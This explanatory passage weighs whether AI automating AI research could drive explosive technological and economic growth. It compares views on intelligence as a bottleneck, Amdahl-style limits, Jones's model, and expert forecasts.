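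Anthropic measured research taste by comparing Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. This is some evidence that AI can learn to choose a good next step, though it comes from a company testing its own product in a single field.

### Faster progress on well-defined tasks only

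AI might speed up some parts of AI research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where checking an answer takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. This could produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. And if training consists of two processes and AI improves only one, the other limits the total gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

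The loop could also continue while the rest of the economy hardly changes. To keep it running, AI needs only the skills that improve AI software, which may be much narrower than those needed to run a hospital or develop a drug. AI could then become extremely good at optimizing code and proving theorems but improve slowly at work where good data are scarce and success is hard to measure.

The narrow skills might still lead to broader ones. A system optimizing only its test scores could, for instance, find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them with almost any job. Nobody knows how likely this is, but it greatly affects how much automated search on well-defined problems could speed up technology in general.

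### Intelligence as the main limit or as one limit among many

Some people who expect explosive growth think human intelligence is the main thing holding technology back. In their view, machines more intelligent than people would take over the work of improving technology, and the economy might then double in months or even weeks.

Others see intelligence as one of many limits on progress, along with machinery, energy, materials and institutions. People who lived 20,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had few tools and almost no economic growth. On this view, later generations grew richer mainly because they inherited more tools and knowledge, and making any advanced tool requires many other tools. Better thinking alone would then speed up progress only modestly.

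Supporters of the second view point out that computers have been far better than people at arithmetic since about 1950 and have overtaken them at many other tasks. Yet world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Many technologies also have little room to improve. Electric motors, for instance, are often already about 90% efficient.

This history is weaker evidence against an explosion in growth than it seems. In Jones's model, even infinite skill at a minority of tasks brings only a modest gain, and the gain becomes very large only when AI takes over most of the other tasks. We would therefore expect slow growth so far whether or not an explosion is coming. Slower population growth may also explain part of the decline. Physical limits restrict how good each machine can be, but AI could still help people build many more machines.

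The views differ more clearly in what they predict for the time when AI can do most of AI research:

| View | AI software, with compute fixed | Drug development | World economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence is the main limit | Each improvement comes sooner than the last | Speeds up greatly | Could double in months or weeks |
| Intelligence is one limit among many | Improves, but soon needs more compute and data | Stays close to its past pace | Grows by a few percent a year |
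| Jones's model | Speeds up greatly if few tasks are left to people | Speeds up by a small factor until machines can run the experiments | The slowest industries hold back the rest |
| AI speeds up only well-defined tasks | Speeds up, perhaps in short spurts | Changes little at first | Changes little at first |

In a METR survey published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predictions, gave an 8% chance. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. That could happen without growth in effective compute tripling if compute turned out to be the bottleneck.

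AI companies could test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If twice the researchers would make little difference without more compute, automated researchers probably wouldn't make much difference either, unless they were much better than people at choosing experiments.
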